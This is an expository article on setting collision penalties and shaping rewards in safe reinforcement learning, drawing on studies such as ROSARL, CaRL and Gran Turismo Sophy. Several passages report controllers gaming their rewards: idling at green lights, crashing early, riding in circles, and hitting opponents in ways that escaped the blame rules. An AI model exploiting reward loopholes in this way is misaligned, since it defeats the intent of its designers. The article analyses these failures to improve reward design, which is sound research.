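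In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes the best controller safe for any task rewards within a known range. They call a controller safe if it has the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state, even if that probability is not zero.

Two properties of the environment enter the calculation:

- The diameter, D, is the longest average time that any controller takes to end an episode. Only controllers that are certain to finish eventually count.
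- The controllability, written here as Δ, is the smallest difference in failure probability between two controllers that start from the same state.

The argument can be put in a few lines. Assume that r_max is at least 0 and r_min at most 0, and ignore discounting. No controller can earn more than r_max × D in an episode or less than r_min × D, so an unsafe controller can gain at most (r_max − r_min) × D over a safe one. Its failure probability is higher by at least Δ, so it pays at least C × Δ more in penalties. The safe controller is therefore certain to score higher if

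**C > (r_max − r_min) × D / Δ**

The assumption about zero is easy to overlook. In a task that subtracts exactly one point at every step, the largest and smallest rewards are both −1, but the designer has to use 0 for r_max because the formula would otherwise seem to require no penalty.

### A four-state example

Nangue Tasse and colleagues introduce the idea with a small "chain-walk" problem, in which they vary the penalty and look at the resulting controller. This section uses a different example, with invented numbers and four states: a start, a footpath, a goal and a ditch. From the start, a robot can cut straight across, which takes one step and lands it in the ditch 20% of the time, or take the footpath, which takes two steps and is always safe. The robot loses one point for each step.

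The shortcut scores −1 − 0.2C and the footpath scores −2, so the footpath is better once C is above 5. With rewards between −1 and 0, D = 2 and Δ = 0.2, the formula gives a higher bound, 1 × 2/0.2 = 10.

The extra 5 points cover task rewards that favour the shortcut more. If the robot lost no points on the shortcut but still lost one for each step on the footpath, the penalty would have to be above 10 for the robot to prefer the footpath. So 10 is the right penalty for a designer who knows only the range of the rewards, but 5 is enough for one who knows that every step loses a point.

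### Whether the bound is exact

The original 2023 theorem also claimed, incorrectly, that any penalty below the bound makes the best controller unsafe, whatever the task rewards. The robot in the example is a counterexample, because it already takes the footpath with a penalty of 7.

The failure is clearer if the footpath takes one step and the shortcut takes two. The safe route is then also the shortest, and the robot takes it without any penalty. D and Δ are unchanged, so the formula still gives 10.

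In the four-state example, for every penalty below the bound there is some set of task rewards that makes the best controller unsafe. This isn't true in general, because D and Δ can come from unrelated decisions. Suppose an environment has two separate rooms, each episode takes place in one of them, and rewards again lie between −1 and 0. In the first room, every route takes one step, and the routes differ in risk by one percentage point. In the second, the longest route takes 100 steps, and the controller chooses between certain safety and certain failure. A penalty just above 100 is enough for either room, but the formula gives 10,000 because it combines the 100 steps from the second room with the one percentage point from the first.

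The definition of controllability has to exclude pairs of controllers that fail equally often, because they would make Δ zero and the penalty infinite. Two different controllers can tie like this if, for instance, they differ only in a part of the environment where nothing can go wrong. The definition also has to exclude controllers that act at random. A robot that takes the shortcut on one run in a thousand fails 0.02% of the time, and one that takes it on one run in a million fails even less, so the differences in risk shrink towards zero. Excluding random controllers doesn't lower the highest achievable score when there are finitely many states and actions, because some controller that doesn't randomise always achieves that score.

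Steering angles and speeds vary continuously, however. A car can pass a parked lorry at a distance of 1 metre, 1.01 metres or 1.001 metres, each with a slightly different risk. Because there is no smallest difference in risk, there may be no finite penalty that makes the best controller minimise it. A larger penalty moves the car further out, until the extra time taken by moving another centimetre offsets the reduction in expected harm.

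Later versions of the work claim less. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove only that the Minmax penalty lies between two bounds, which they calculate from the diameter and the controllability. They also show that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every large environment. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) propose a practical algorithm, and their abstract does not claim an exact penalty.

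### Estimating the penalty during training

According to the 2026 paper, the algorithm tracks the highest and lowest state values (its estimates of the return still to come) and uses the difference between them as the penalty, rather than measuring D or Δ directly. This works with any reinforcement-learning method that estimates values and adds no settings for the designer to tune.

In a world without accidents, the highest value is at most r_max × D and the lowest at least r_min × D, so the difference between them stands in for the top of the formula. Nothing in the rule explicitly divides by Δ. But the penalty itself feeds back into the estimates, which has a similar effect. Suppose that, from the worst state, the current controller fails with probability f, and that task rewards alone would put the highest and lowest values A points apart. The penalty then settles at roughly C = A + fC,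 or A/(1 − f). If the controller fails half the time from its worst state, the penalty doubles, and at 99% it is 100 times as large. If the program often visits a state from which failure is certain, the penalty could keep on rising. (This is a rough calculation, not a result from the paper.)

The first tests used a gridworld, a board of squares on which a simulated robot must reach a goal without stepping into lava. With some probability, the robot slips and doesn't move as intended. When it never slipped, a fairly small penalty was enough for it to reach the goal safely and quickly. With more slipping, the program arrived at a larger penalty, and the robot took a longer route away from the lava. It still failed more often, which was unavoidable because it started next to the lava.

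Nangue Tasse and colleagues ran a harder test on a Safety Gym course in which a collision ends the episode. They added their penalty to TRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and compared the result with plain TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). The last two are designed to keep expected harm within a limit, which the researchers set to zero.

All three alternatives earned high returns but kept colliding, and their episodes were short. The version with the estimated penalty collided far less often. Its returns were lower because the task rewarded the robot at every step for moving towards the goal, and the safer routes were less direct. In another Safety Gym task, with a single pillar in the way, the program performed about equally well under three levels of random disturbance.

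This is good evidence that an estimated penalty can work in a fairly complicated simulator, but weaker evidence against safety limits in general. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that researchers usually test those methods with a much looser limit, such as a total cost of 25 per episode, and that the methods perform worst with a limit of zero. A designer who can tolerate a small amount of harm would want a comparison at that level.

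### A penalty as a detour

Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, interpret penalties without using probabilities. They express the penalty for entering a bad region as a multiple of the penalty for one step. In a deterministic world, this multiple is the largest number of extra steps the controller will take to avoid the region. If the penalty is 0.1 for each step and 5 for entering the region, the controller will accept a detour of up to 50 extra steps and go through the region if the detour is any longer.

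Someone who knows the site could then tell the designer how far out of its way the machine should go. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a lorry that must avoid certain neighbourhoods when it carries hazardous materials but can drive through them otherwise.

They apply the multiple repeatedly to put several kinds of bad behaviour in order. With a step cost of 0.1 and a multiple of 50, the penalties are:

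| Behaviour | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One ordinary step | 0.1 |
| Passing through a bad region | 5 |
| Passing through one of the worst regions | 250 |
| Ending the run in a bad place | 250 |
| Ending the run in one of the worst places | 12,500 |

The controller should cross up to 50 bad regions to stay out of one of the worst. For it to always prefer bad regions to the worst ones, this multiple must be at least as large as the longest detour the environment could require. Leahy and colleagues show how to derive a sufficient value when the layout is known. When it is not, they suggest estimating the value from experience, choosing it by judgement or setting it very high.

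With chance involved, the length of an acceptable detour depends on how much risk it removes:

longest worthwhile detour = C × reduction in accident probability / cost per step

In the four-state example, the robot is indifferent at a penalty of 5 because reducing the risk by 20 percentage points is then worth exactly one extra step. If a delivery vehicle loses 0.01 points per second and 100 points for a collision, it should wait up to 100 seconds to avoid a 1% chance of a collision, or 10 seconds to avoid a 0.1% chance. A designer who finds either wait absurd knows, before training anything, that the collision penalty or the time penalty is wrong.

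### The lowest risk and an acceptable one

The Minmax penalty makes the controller take any detour the environment allows in return for any reduction in risk, which few designers want. Of the four delivery vehicles, the parked one has the lowest accident rate. Nangue Tasse and colleagues exclude it by considering only controllers that eventually finish, but a vehicle moving at walking pace might qualify. If it had an accident in one run out of 10,000 and delivered two parcels, it would be the safe controller by their definition, rather than the careful vehicle that delivers eight.

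This conflict does not arise in a deterministic world, at least in theory, because the machine can avoid failure completely. With a large penalty, the best controller is the most productive of the safe ones. But that controller may pass very close to an irrecoverable state, because doing so brings no penalty when every action goes exactly as planned. On a real machine, a gust of wind or a worn tyre could then cause an accident.

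As one remedy, Massiani et al. combine penalties with entropy regularisation in *Viability of Future Actions*. Entropy regularisation is a common technique that rewards a controller for keeping some randomness in its actions. A controller that acts partly at random does better where many different actions are safe, so in their experiments it learned to favour such places and coped better with disturbances. They also show that training with penalties can come arbitrarily close to solving the problem with a strict safety constraint.

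The Minmax approach also treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, and suggest multiplying the penalty by a weight for each kind of harm. With a small weight, the robot would pass close to the hazard, and with a large one it would take the longest way round. Choosing the weights still requires someone to judge how much risk is acceptable, which the calculated penalty seemed to make unnecessary.

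The indifference point is therefore the better starting place for a designer who has an acceptable failure rate in mind, and the bounds serve as a check. A penalty far above the bound does not improve the best controller, but it can still affect training. In the chain-walk problem, penalties larger than necessary slowed learning.

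## Why penalised controllers stop acting or crash early

Bounds and indifference points compare trained controllers, so they don't cover the early stages of training. A penalty that ranks trained controllers correctly can still score an untrained one below a controller that doesn't move. In some tasks, controllers have stopped moving or learned to crash almost immediately.

### The inaction trap

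The novice delivery vehicle outscores a parked one only when the penalty C is below 4, but the careful vehicle outscores the fast one only when C is above about 44. Any fixed penalty high enough to favour careful driving at the end of training therefore makes parking the better choice at the start.

A training program changes the controller a little at a time, and it can raise the score either by making the vehicle drive better or by making it drive less. Suppose that the novice sets off in a fraction f of its runs and stays parked in the rest. Then

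score = f × (R − C × p)

With C = 100, R = 2 and p = 0.5, the bracket is −48. Setting off in one fewer run per hundred raises the score by 0.48 points. Reducing the collision probability by one percentage point raises it by f points, which is one point at first. However, the program can drive less just by pressing the accelerator more weakly everywhere, whereas to drive better it has to discover separate responses, such as braking for a van in one place and steering round a bollard in another.

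As f falls, improving the controller's skill raises the score by less. At f = 0.05, reducing the collision probability by a percentage point adds only 0.05 points, while driving less still raises the score by as much as before. Only 50 runs in every 1,000 contain any driving to learn from, and at f = 0 none do. Most algorithms add some randomness to the controller's actions, but a brief random press on the accelerator moves the vehicle a metre or two, which is too short a distance to deliver anything. The program therefore never produces the careful vehicle, which would score 7.5.

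Parking wins whenever C is greater than R/p, the number of parcels delivered per collision.

*IMAGINE* (2026) describes this in simulated robots that explored indoor spaces together. The researchers expected that ending the episode at a collision would teach the robots to avoid collisions, and they added a penalty of 3 points. The robots learned to stay still. Because the early ending and the penalty were used together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Inaction can also include harmless movement, such as the spinning of the evolved car in the study by Eraqi and colleagues.

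Other penalties have had no such effect, usually because standing still already scored poorly. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 5 on their lava board and found that larger ones lengthened training but did not prevent it. The robot loses 0.1 points for every step on that board, and the program chooses a random move one time in ten, so the robot keeps gathering experience. *The One RING* (2024) trained an indoor navigation controller on robots of many sizes and also penalised each step. A collision penalty of 0.1 reduced the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03% and raised the share of runs without any collision from 46.9% to 60.6%.

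A penalty can even speed up learning if it encourages a technique the task needs anyway. In *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025), a penalty encouraged a robot hand to touch the keys only with its fingertips. Without it, the hand spent a long time exploiting the simulator's soft contact physics to force its fingertips inside the piano. The penalised version improved much faster at first, but both versions reached the same accuracy after about two million episodes.

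### What ending a run is worth

A collision that ends the run also cancels all later rewards and penalties. The effect on the controller's total score depends on whether it was gaining or losing points.

Suppose a vehicle earns one point per second in a run of 300 seconds. Even with no collision penalty, it loses 200 points if it crashes after 100 seconds, but only 5 if it crashes after 295. The implicit penalty for crashing therefore shrinks to almost nothing by the end of the run.

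*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in nuPlan, a driving simulator built from recorded traffic. Each simulation lasts 15 seconds, and the reward depended mainly on the share of the route completed. A car could finish the route early and then had almost no reward left to lose. The controllers drove aggressively to make quick progress and did less to avoid collisions.

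The revised score includes a bonus for every time step the car survives until the end of the simulation. Survival is worth 60 of the 100 available points, and the route is worth 40. A car that finishes the route halfway through the simulation and then crashes scores about 70 instead of 100. Without the bonus, it would score 99, because the collision penalty is only 1 point.

The bonus also makes idling more attractive. A car that stays parked for 15 seconds would score 60, whereas one that drives half the route and crashes halfway through the simulation scores about 50. But nuPlan starts each car at the speed of the human driver in the recording, so even an untrained controller has to drive.

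With negative step rewards, a crash can be the cheapest way out. In another invented example, a vehicle gets 50 points for arriving and loses 1 point per second. The run ends on arrival, on a collision or after 120 seconds. A skilled controller always arrives after 80 seconds. A novice arrives after 100 seconds in half its runs and crashes after 50 seconds in the other half. The scores are:

| Behaviour | C = 20 | C = 50 | C = 110 | C = 200 |
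|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park for the whole run | −120 | −120 | −120 | −120 |
| Crash after 5 seconds | −25 | −55 | −115 | −205 |
| Drive like the novice | −60 | −75 | −105 | −150 |
| Drive like the skilled controller | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 |

At C = 20, crashing at once scores higher than even skilled driving. At C = 50, skilled driving scores highest, but the novice can't yet drive that well and would still score higher by crashing sooner. At C = 200, it would score higher by parking. The novice can crash at once, park or drive as it does now, and its current driving scores best of the three only when C is between 90 and 140.

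Without the time penalty, that range would be 0 to 50. A time penalty therefore lets a designer use a stricter collision penalty early in training, because it penalises parking. *GLST* (2026), which trains navigation controllers, includes a constant penalty per step to discourage standing still. But a time penalty also sets a lower limit on the collision penalty, 90 in the example, below which the beginner does best by crashing.

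A bonus for staying alive reverses these effects. Adding 2 points per second turns the loss of 1 point per second into a gain of 1. The early crash now scores 5 − C, so it is no longer worthwhile. But parking scores 120 and the novice scores 100 − C/2, so the novice does better to park whatever the penalty. The skilled controller scores 130, only 10 more than parking. A bonus of 3 points per second would give 240 for parking and 210 for skilled driving, because a car that arrives ends the run and stops collecting points. The nuPlan bonus avoids this last problem because the simulation continues after the car arrives.

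In the chain-walk problem, a controller can also lose fewer points by failing early. Each step loses a point and the unsafe state is nearer than the goal, so with a penalty of 1 the best controller heads straight for the unsafe state. A penalty above 2 prevents this if every action works as intended. The penalty has to be larger if the robot is likely to get stuck on the way to the goal, because each extra step loses another point.

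*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports a possible example in a robot arm that reaches for a goal among pillars. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and a controller trained without an extra penalty for being near the pillars collapsed to a 100% collision rate. The reward subtracts the distance to the goal and a constant penalty at every step. At the default settings, a collision subtracts 0.2 points, so an arm more than 0.2 units from the goal could lose more from one further step than from hitting a pillar. If the collision penalty was similar in the preliminary runs, crashing early would often have earned a higher total reward. But the controller could also have collapsed because it failed to learn for some other reason.

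### Timid racing in Gran Turismo

In an older case, researchers tried several collision penalties on one task while developing Gran Turismo Sophy, a controller for a PlayStation racing game. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) rewarded the controller for progress along the track and penalised it for leaving the track, hitting walls and colliding with other cars.

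The reward for progress alone already made the controller passive. If the car in front was fast enough, the controller learned to follow it, because following earned plenty of reward without the danger of overtaking. The researchers added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby opponents and an equal deduction for losing it.

Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes early penalties that subtracted points for any collision, whoever caused it. In tests against skilled players, the car sometimes braked too cautiously near opponents or gave way as they approached. To show the effect more clearly, the researchers trained a version with very large penalties. It pulled off to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone. It could still earn the reward for progress on an empty track, so it avoided only the part of the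 task that involved other cars.

The researchers then tried to penalise only the collisions that the controller caused. Every rule for assigning blame left gaps, and the controller learned to hit opponents in ways that escaped the penalty. About a week before a public race in July 2021, expert players warned that stewards would disqualify the cars for poor sportsmanship. The researchers settled on a small penalty for any collision, with larger ones for hitting a car from behind and, on the fastest track, for other clear faults. Wurman and colleagues report that raising only the general penalty on that track had made the controller very timid.

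The small general penalty no longer caused the timidity seen in the first tests. Sony AI attributes this to the controller having become better at driving near other cars and having trained against better opponents. This fits the R/p rule, since if a controller can race side by side without touching, its expected penalty for doing so is smaller. But Sony AI had also changed the learning algorithm, the network and the way opponents were described to the controller, so the comparison with the first tests shows only that some combination of these changes helped.

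To isolate the effect of the choice of opponents, the researchers later trained five controllers against each of three groups of opponents and raced them against the finished version. Controllers trained against aggressive opponents learned that being near another car usually led to a collision, so they kept away from other cars and were uncompetitive. Those trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. Those trained against a mix of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained opponents did best on both competitiveness and collisions. How much a penalty affects a controller's boldness therefore depends on the danger of the training scenarios as well as the size of the penalty.

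When Wurman and colleagues also removed parts of the collision penalty and retrained, the controllers became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. Without the penalty for leaving the track, lap times were about 0.6 seconds slower, and the share of laps within the track limits fell from 98% to 90%.

Four human champions beat four copies of the controller by 86 points to 70 in July 2021. After further changes to the training, the controllers won a rematch in October by 104 to 52.

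### Raising the penalty in stages

Knox and colleagues suggested starting with a lower penalty and raising it to its true value during training. In the delivery example, the penalty could rise as the vehicle improves. The novice tolerates a penalty of only 4, but a vehicle that has learned to deliver five parcels with a 10% collision rate tolerates up to 50, and the fast vehicle up to 200.

A designer could therefore start at C = 3. At that level the program will probably arrive at something like the fast vehicle, which ranks first. Raising the penalty to 100 then leaves the fast vehicle with 5 points, while parking earns nothing and careful driving earns 7.5, so the program can keep improving without stopping the vehicle. An immediate jump to 1,000 would leave the fast vehicle with −40 points and make parking attractive again. A designer can measure R and p during training and keep the penalty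 below their ratio. (Algorithms that adjust the weight on harm automatically, covered in a later section, respond to the measured harm instead.)

*SEA-Nav* (2026) applies a related schedule to a four-legged robot, but varies the probability that a collision ends the run. This probability starts low, so the robot can keep exploring after most collisions. A counter goes up when the robot finishes close to its goal and down when it finishes far away, and the probability rises with the counter. When a collision ends the run, the program subtracts a penalty and returns the robot to its state about two seconds before the collision, so it can practise the difficult manoeuvre again without first walking the whole route. Any improvement could come from the schedule or from the extra practice, so it only indirectly supports raising a penalty gradually.

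Starting from a controller that can already do the job avoids the early stage. A vehicle that has learned from human drivers to deliver six parcels with a 3% collision rate can face a penalty of up to 200 from the start. Jaeger and colleagues describe earlier work by Lu et al. in which the reward consisted only of penalties for colliding and leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, the best controller under that reward never moves. The car still learned to drive because the researchers also trained it to imitate human driving, and because the recorded traffic in their simulator would run into a stationary car. Imitation can thus keep a controller moving even when the reward gives it no reason to, but the controller may stop moving if reinforcement learning continues without imitation.

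### Letting the run continue after a collision

If a collision doesn't end the run, the controller can still earn reward afterwards. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), simulated cars get 1 point for reaching their goal and lose 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road, but they can keep driving afterwards. A controller early in training that hits something once and still reaches its goal scores 0.25, which is better than staying parked. If the collision ended the run, it would score −0.75.

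Continuing the run after a collision helps a controller early in training, but it makes the reward more lenient towards trained controllers unless the designer also raises the penalty. By the same calculation, a car that always arrives can average one and a third collisions per trip before it would score better by staying parked, and no one would accept that rate on a road.

The robot-arm researchers also changed the task so that a collision does not end the run. Their pillars have no physical body, so the arm can pass through one and still reach the goal, but it loses 0.2 points for every step it spends inside. Because the run continues, the arm can no longer escape the penalties for time and distance by crashing early.

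*Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) keeps the full cost of a collision while letting a mobile robot continue. Ending an episode normally does two separate jobs. In the calculation, it stops later rewards from counting towards the action that caused the crash. In the simulator, it sends the robot back to the start. The researchers kept the first and postponed the second:

1. When the robot collides, the program records the penalty as the last reward of an episode.
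2. The robot carries on from where it is, until it has used up a fixed allowance of collisions.
3. If its next action causes another collision, the program records that as another failure with its own penalty.
4. If its next action takes it clear of the obstacle, the program leaves that single step out of the training data.

Any collision ends the run when the robot is tested, so Step 4 is meant to keep it from learning that it can continue after one. The robot still practises on the rest of the route, which a beginner would otherwise rarely reach. This addresses the shortage of experience, but a large penalty could still make it stop, because the program values a collision exactly as if the run had ended.

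### Multiplying the reward down

Because a multiplicative penalty can't push a score below the parked vehicle's zero, the novice is never better off parked, however strict the factor.

But this makes the penalty too weak for the finished delivery vehicles. Suppose the factor is as harsh as possible, so that a collision cancels everything the vehicle earned in that run, and that runs with a collision would otherwise have earned the average amount. The fast vehicle then scores 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 and the careful one 8 × 0.995 = 7.96. The fast vehicle still scores higher because a collision can't take away more than the credit for one run's parcels.

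Jaeger and colleagues get round this by limiting what a fast car can earn. Their reward at each step is

**share of the route completed in this step × soft penalty factors − terminal penalty**

The whole route is worth 100 points, and driving faster adds nothing. A car that crashes halfway in 5% of its runs averages about 97.4 points, while one that does so in 0.5% averages about 99.7. The safer car scores higher even though the terminal penalty for a collision is only 1 point.

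The soft factors lie between 0 and 1. The speeding factor falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the car goes from the limit to 8 km/h above it. The car earns nothing while it drives on the pavement or in the oncoming lane. If a forecast shows a collision within the next second at current speeds, the car earns half its usual reward for the next 500 steps (50 seconds in the CARLA simulator). Uncomfortable driving reduces the reward by at most half. Jaeger and colleagues explain that if an untrained controller can't avoid triggering a factor, that factor has to stay above zero, because otherwise the controller would earn nothing and have nothing to learn from.

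They kept the terminal penalty small for the same reason. A car early in training that crashes after 5% of the route scores 4 points before soft penalties. With a penalty of 10, it would score −5, which is worse than the 0 it would get by not starting. With a penalty of 1, only a car that crashes in the first 1% of the route scores below a parked one. A run also ends if the car stays still for 90 seconds, so the program doesn't spend long on parked cars.

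Discounting weakens the incentive to be careful, however. The program used a discount factor of 0.99 at ten steps per second, so a crash effectively costs the controller about ten seconds of future progress. At the finished car's average speed of 16.4 km/h on a 1 km training route, that is about 4.6 points, plus 1 for the terminal penalty. Waiting for one second costs about 0.44 points. By this reckoning, a one-second wait is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a crash by about 8 percentage points. (This is a rough calculation that ignores the soft factors, not a result from the paper.)

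The main experiment compared this reward with the one from Roach, an earlier driving controller. Roach's reward adds up separate terms for matching a desired speed, position and direction. The researchers trained both with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and varied the mini-batch size, which is the number of recorded steps that the program averages over for each update. They measured the driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction:

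| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, the Roach controller stood still on many routes but kept collecting reward for its position and direction. Even with ordinary settings, some cars learned to wait at green lights. A car stopped at a red light gets the full speed reward, and red lights in CARLA last a long time, so waiting through a green light for the next red was an easy and safe way to collect reward. This inaction came from rewards that a stationary car could collect, so lowering the collision penalty wouldn't necessarily have fixed it.

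Since the two rewards differ in many ways, this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of multiplication itself. In a more direct test, they changed the factors for comfort, speed and near-collisions into terms added to the reward, which matched nuPlan's scoring. In nuPlan, where cars start in motion, the controller's score rose by about 2.5 points, though it also trained on twice as much data. In preliminary CARLA runs, the added terms made performance worse because a stationary car could earn the maximum score on all three.

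The final CARLA version trained on 300 million steps, 30 times as many as Roach. It scored 64 against Roach's 22, completed more of its routes on average (82% against 77%), and had an 85% lower rate of collisions with other vehicles. Much of the improvement came from the extra data, since a similar version scored 31 after 10 million steps. PDM-Lite, a controller with hand-written rules and advance information about each test scenario, scored higher still, at 73. It completed every route but drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h, and had four and a half times as many infractions for driving too slowly.

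## Penalising danger before an accident happens

In the delivery example, a vehicle loses points only when it hits something. A designer can also subtract points for signs that a collision is becoming likely, such as a short distance to an obstacle, a high closing speed or a warning from a network trained to recognise danger. Unlike a collision, being close to an obstacle may do no harm, so a penalty for it needs its own justification. The penalty might help the controller learn sooner to avoid collisions, or closeness might be bad in itself.

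### Why collisions alone teach slowly

Suppose the delivery vehicle has to drive past a parked van and hits it once in every 1,000 passes. It has about a 90% chance of never touching the van in 100 practice runs. In runs without a collision, a pass with a centimetre to spare scores the same as one with a metre to spare, so training does not favour the wider pass. If the score also subtracts points for time, training favours the closer pass because it is shorter.

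A graded penalty distinguishes between the two passes in every run. Ziyi Hao's *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, the study of a robot arm reaching past two pillars, measured how much this can help. With a penalty that grew as the arm's tip approached a pillar, the median training run had stopped colliding for good by the first check, at 15,000 steps. Without it, the median was 127,500 steps, and 9 of the 30 runs were still colliding when training ended at 150,000. However, the arm with the graded penalty reached its goal slightly less often by the end (93.5% of the time, against 99% without it).

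### Extra rewards that cancel out

An extra reward can speed up learning but lead to the wrong behaviour. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes how Randløv and Alstrøm tried to train a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, the bicycle loses 1 point for every step and gains 3 extra for a step towards the goal. It therefore gains 1 point overall by taking a step forward and a step back, and it can repeat this forever.

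Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state a number, Φ, called its potential, which can be any rough guess at how good the state is. At each step, the program adds

**F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)**

If the bicycle's potential Φ rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, and γ = 1, a step forward adds 3 points to the reward and a step back subtracts 3. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* explains that an ordinary shaping term adds the value of Φ at every step, whereas the potential-based form gives a bonus only when Φ improves.

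Adding up three steps shows why this works. Call the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and discount each step as usual:

- The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀).
- The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁).
- The third adds γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After N steps, the total is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), whatever route the controller took.

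The starting state does not depend on the controller, so subtracting Φ(s₀) changes every controller's return from that state by the same amount. If the other term is zero, the ranking of controllers stays the same. A loop can't raise the total, although *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that individual steps in the loop may still earn positive extra rewards.

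Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any extra reward that lacks this form may change which controller is best.

### What must hold when a run ends

The term γᴺΦ(s_N) goes to zero in a task that never ends, as long as the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. In an episodic task, the term depends on the state where the controller finishes, so it can change the ranking of controllers.

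*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals, each one step away. The first has no reward but a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 but a potential of 10. With shaping, going to the first earns 1,000γ and going to the second earns 100 + 10γ. The controller therefore goes to the goal with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

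The remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where a run ends, even if it ends because time runs out. The same state can keep its usual potential when it comes up in the middle of another run. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the extra reward on the final step instead, but this only moves the problem back a step, because the potential of the second-to-last state then stays in the total.

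When the potential represents danger, the zero rule gives the vehicle back its early penalty even if it crashes, which looks odd. Suppose the designer sets Φ to −C times the probability of a collision, with C = 100, and ignores discounting. When the vehicle pulls alongside the van at high speed, with a 1% chance of hitting it, the potential drops from 0 to −1 and the vehicle immediately loses a point. If it gets past safely, the potential returns to 0 and the vehicle gets the point back. If it hits the van, the run ends and the potential is again 0, so the vehicle still gets the point back and loses 99 points at the collision instead of 100.

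That refund is necessary. After the vehicle has pulled alongside, it gains 1 point in 99% of cases and loses 99 points in the other 1%, for an average of zero. The vehicle therefore receives the whole expected penalty for the manoeuvre when it takes the risk, and in every run rather than in one run out of 100. Withholding the refund after a crash would only add a point to the collision penalty.

This also means that potential-based shaping can't make up for a collision penalty that is too small. With C = 30, the fast delivery vehicle outscores the careful one with or without shaping.

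Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a program given these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with estimates of return based on the potential. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the highest return obtainable from each state, which would leave the program little to learn. Nobody knows these returns in advance, but in theory a poor guess affects only the speed of learning.

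The guarantee holds even if the potential changes during training, so *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) can use a model that interprets images and text to supply the potential and keep improving it.

Another way to protect the final result is to fade out the extra reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that one team published a way to convert any extra reward into potential-based form, and that Behboudian and colleagues later showed the conversion could change which controller is best. Behboudian and colleagues proposed shrinking the extra reward during training instead.

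### When a careful pass scores worse than stopping

An ordinary proximity penalty subtracts points at every step near an obstacle and never restores them. Knox and colleagues found no discussion of a guarantee like the one above in the driving papers they examined closely.

Suppose that the deliveries beyond the parked van are worth 8 points, a collision costs 100, and the designer subtracts 2 points for each second the vehicle spends within a metre of the van. A slow pass takes 5 seconds and has a 0.1% chance of a collision. A fast pass takes 2.5 seconds and has a 1% chance. The vehicle can also stop before it reaches the van. The scores are:

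| Behaviour | Collision penalty only | Plus the proximity penalty | Plus potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop before the van | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass slowly | 7.9 | −2.1 | 7.9 |
| Pass fast | 7 | 2 | 7 |

(The last column assumes no discounting and a potential of zero at the start.)

The proximity penalty makes the careful pass score worse than stopping, and it makes the fast pass, which is ten times as likely to end in a collision, score best of the three. The fast vehicle loses less because it spends less time near the van. Applying the penalty per metre travelled near the van, instead of per second, would remove the advantage of going faster, but the careful pass could still score worse than stopping unless the penalty were also given a smaller weight.

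### Risk ellipses at intersections

Abouelazm and colleagues made their risk term depend on speed and direction as well as distance. When a run ends, their car gets up to 50 points for arriving, loses 50 for leaving the road and loses between 25 and 50 for a collision, depending on its speed. At every other step, the reward is

**rules + progress + risk + 0.25 × driving style + 0.0625 × comfort**

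The rules term is −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Progress is the distance the car covers in the step divided by the most it could cover. Driving style means keeping near a target speed and the lane centre. Risk has the same priority as progress and combines two equally weighted penalties, one based on fixed clearances and the other on clearances that depend on how the vehicles are moving.

For cars that don't cross each other's path, both penalties use the same formula. Write x for the gap between the cars lengthways, y for the gap sideways, and r for the desired gap in each direction:

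penalty = [(x/r_x)ᵃ + (y/r_y)ᵇ + 1]⁻⁴

The exponents a and b are 2 or 4, depending on the situation. When the cars touch, the penalty is 1. For a car directly behind another, with a desired gap of 2 metres, it is 0.78 at 1 metre, 0.06 at 2 metres and below 0.001 at 3 metres. Points with equal penalties form a rounded, roughly elliptical shape around the other car. (As printed, the formula measures each gap from the point of contact, so the penalty would fall again once the cars overlap in that direction. The program presumably treats an overlap as a gap of zero.)

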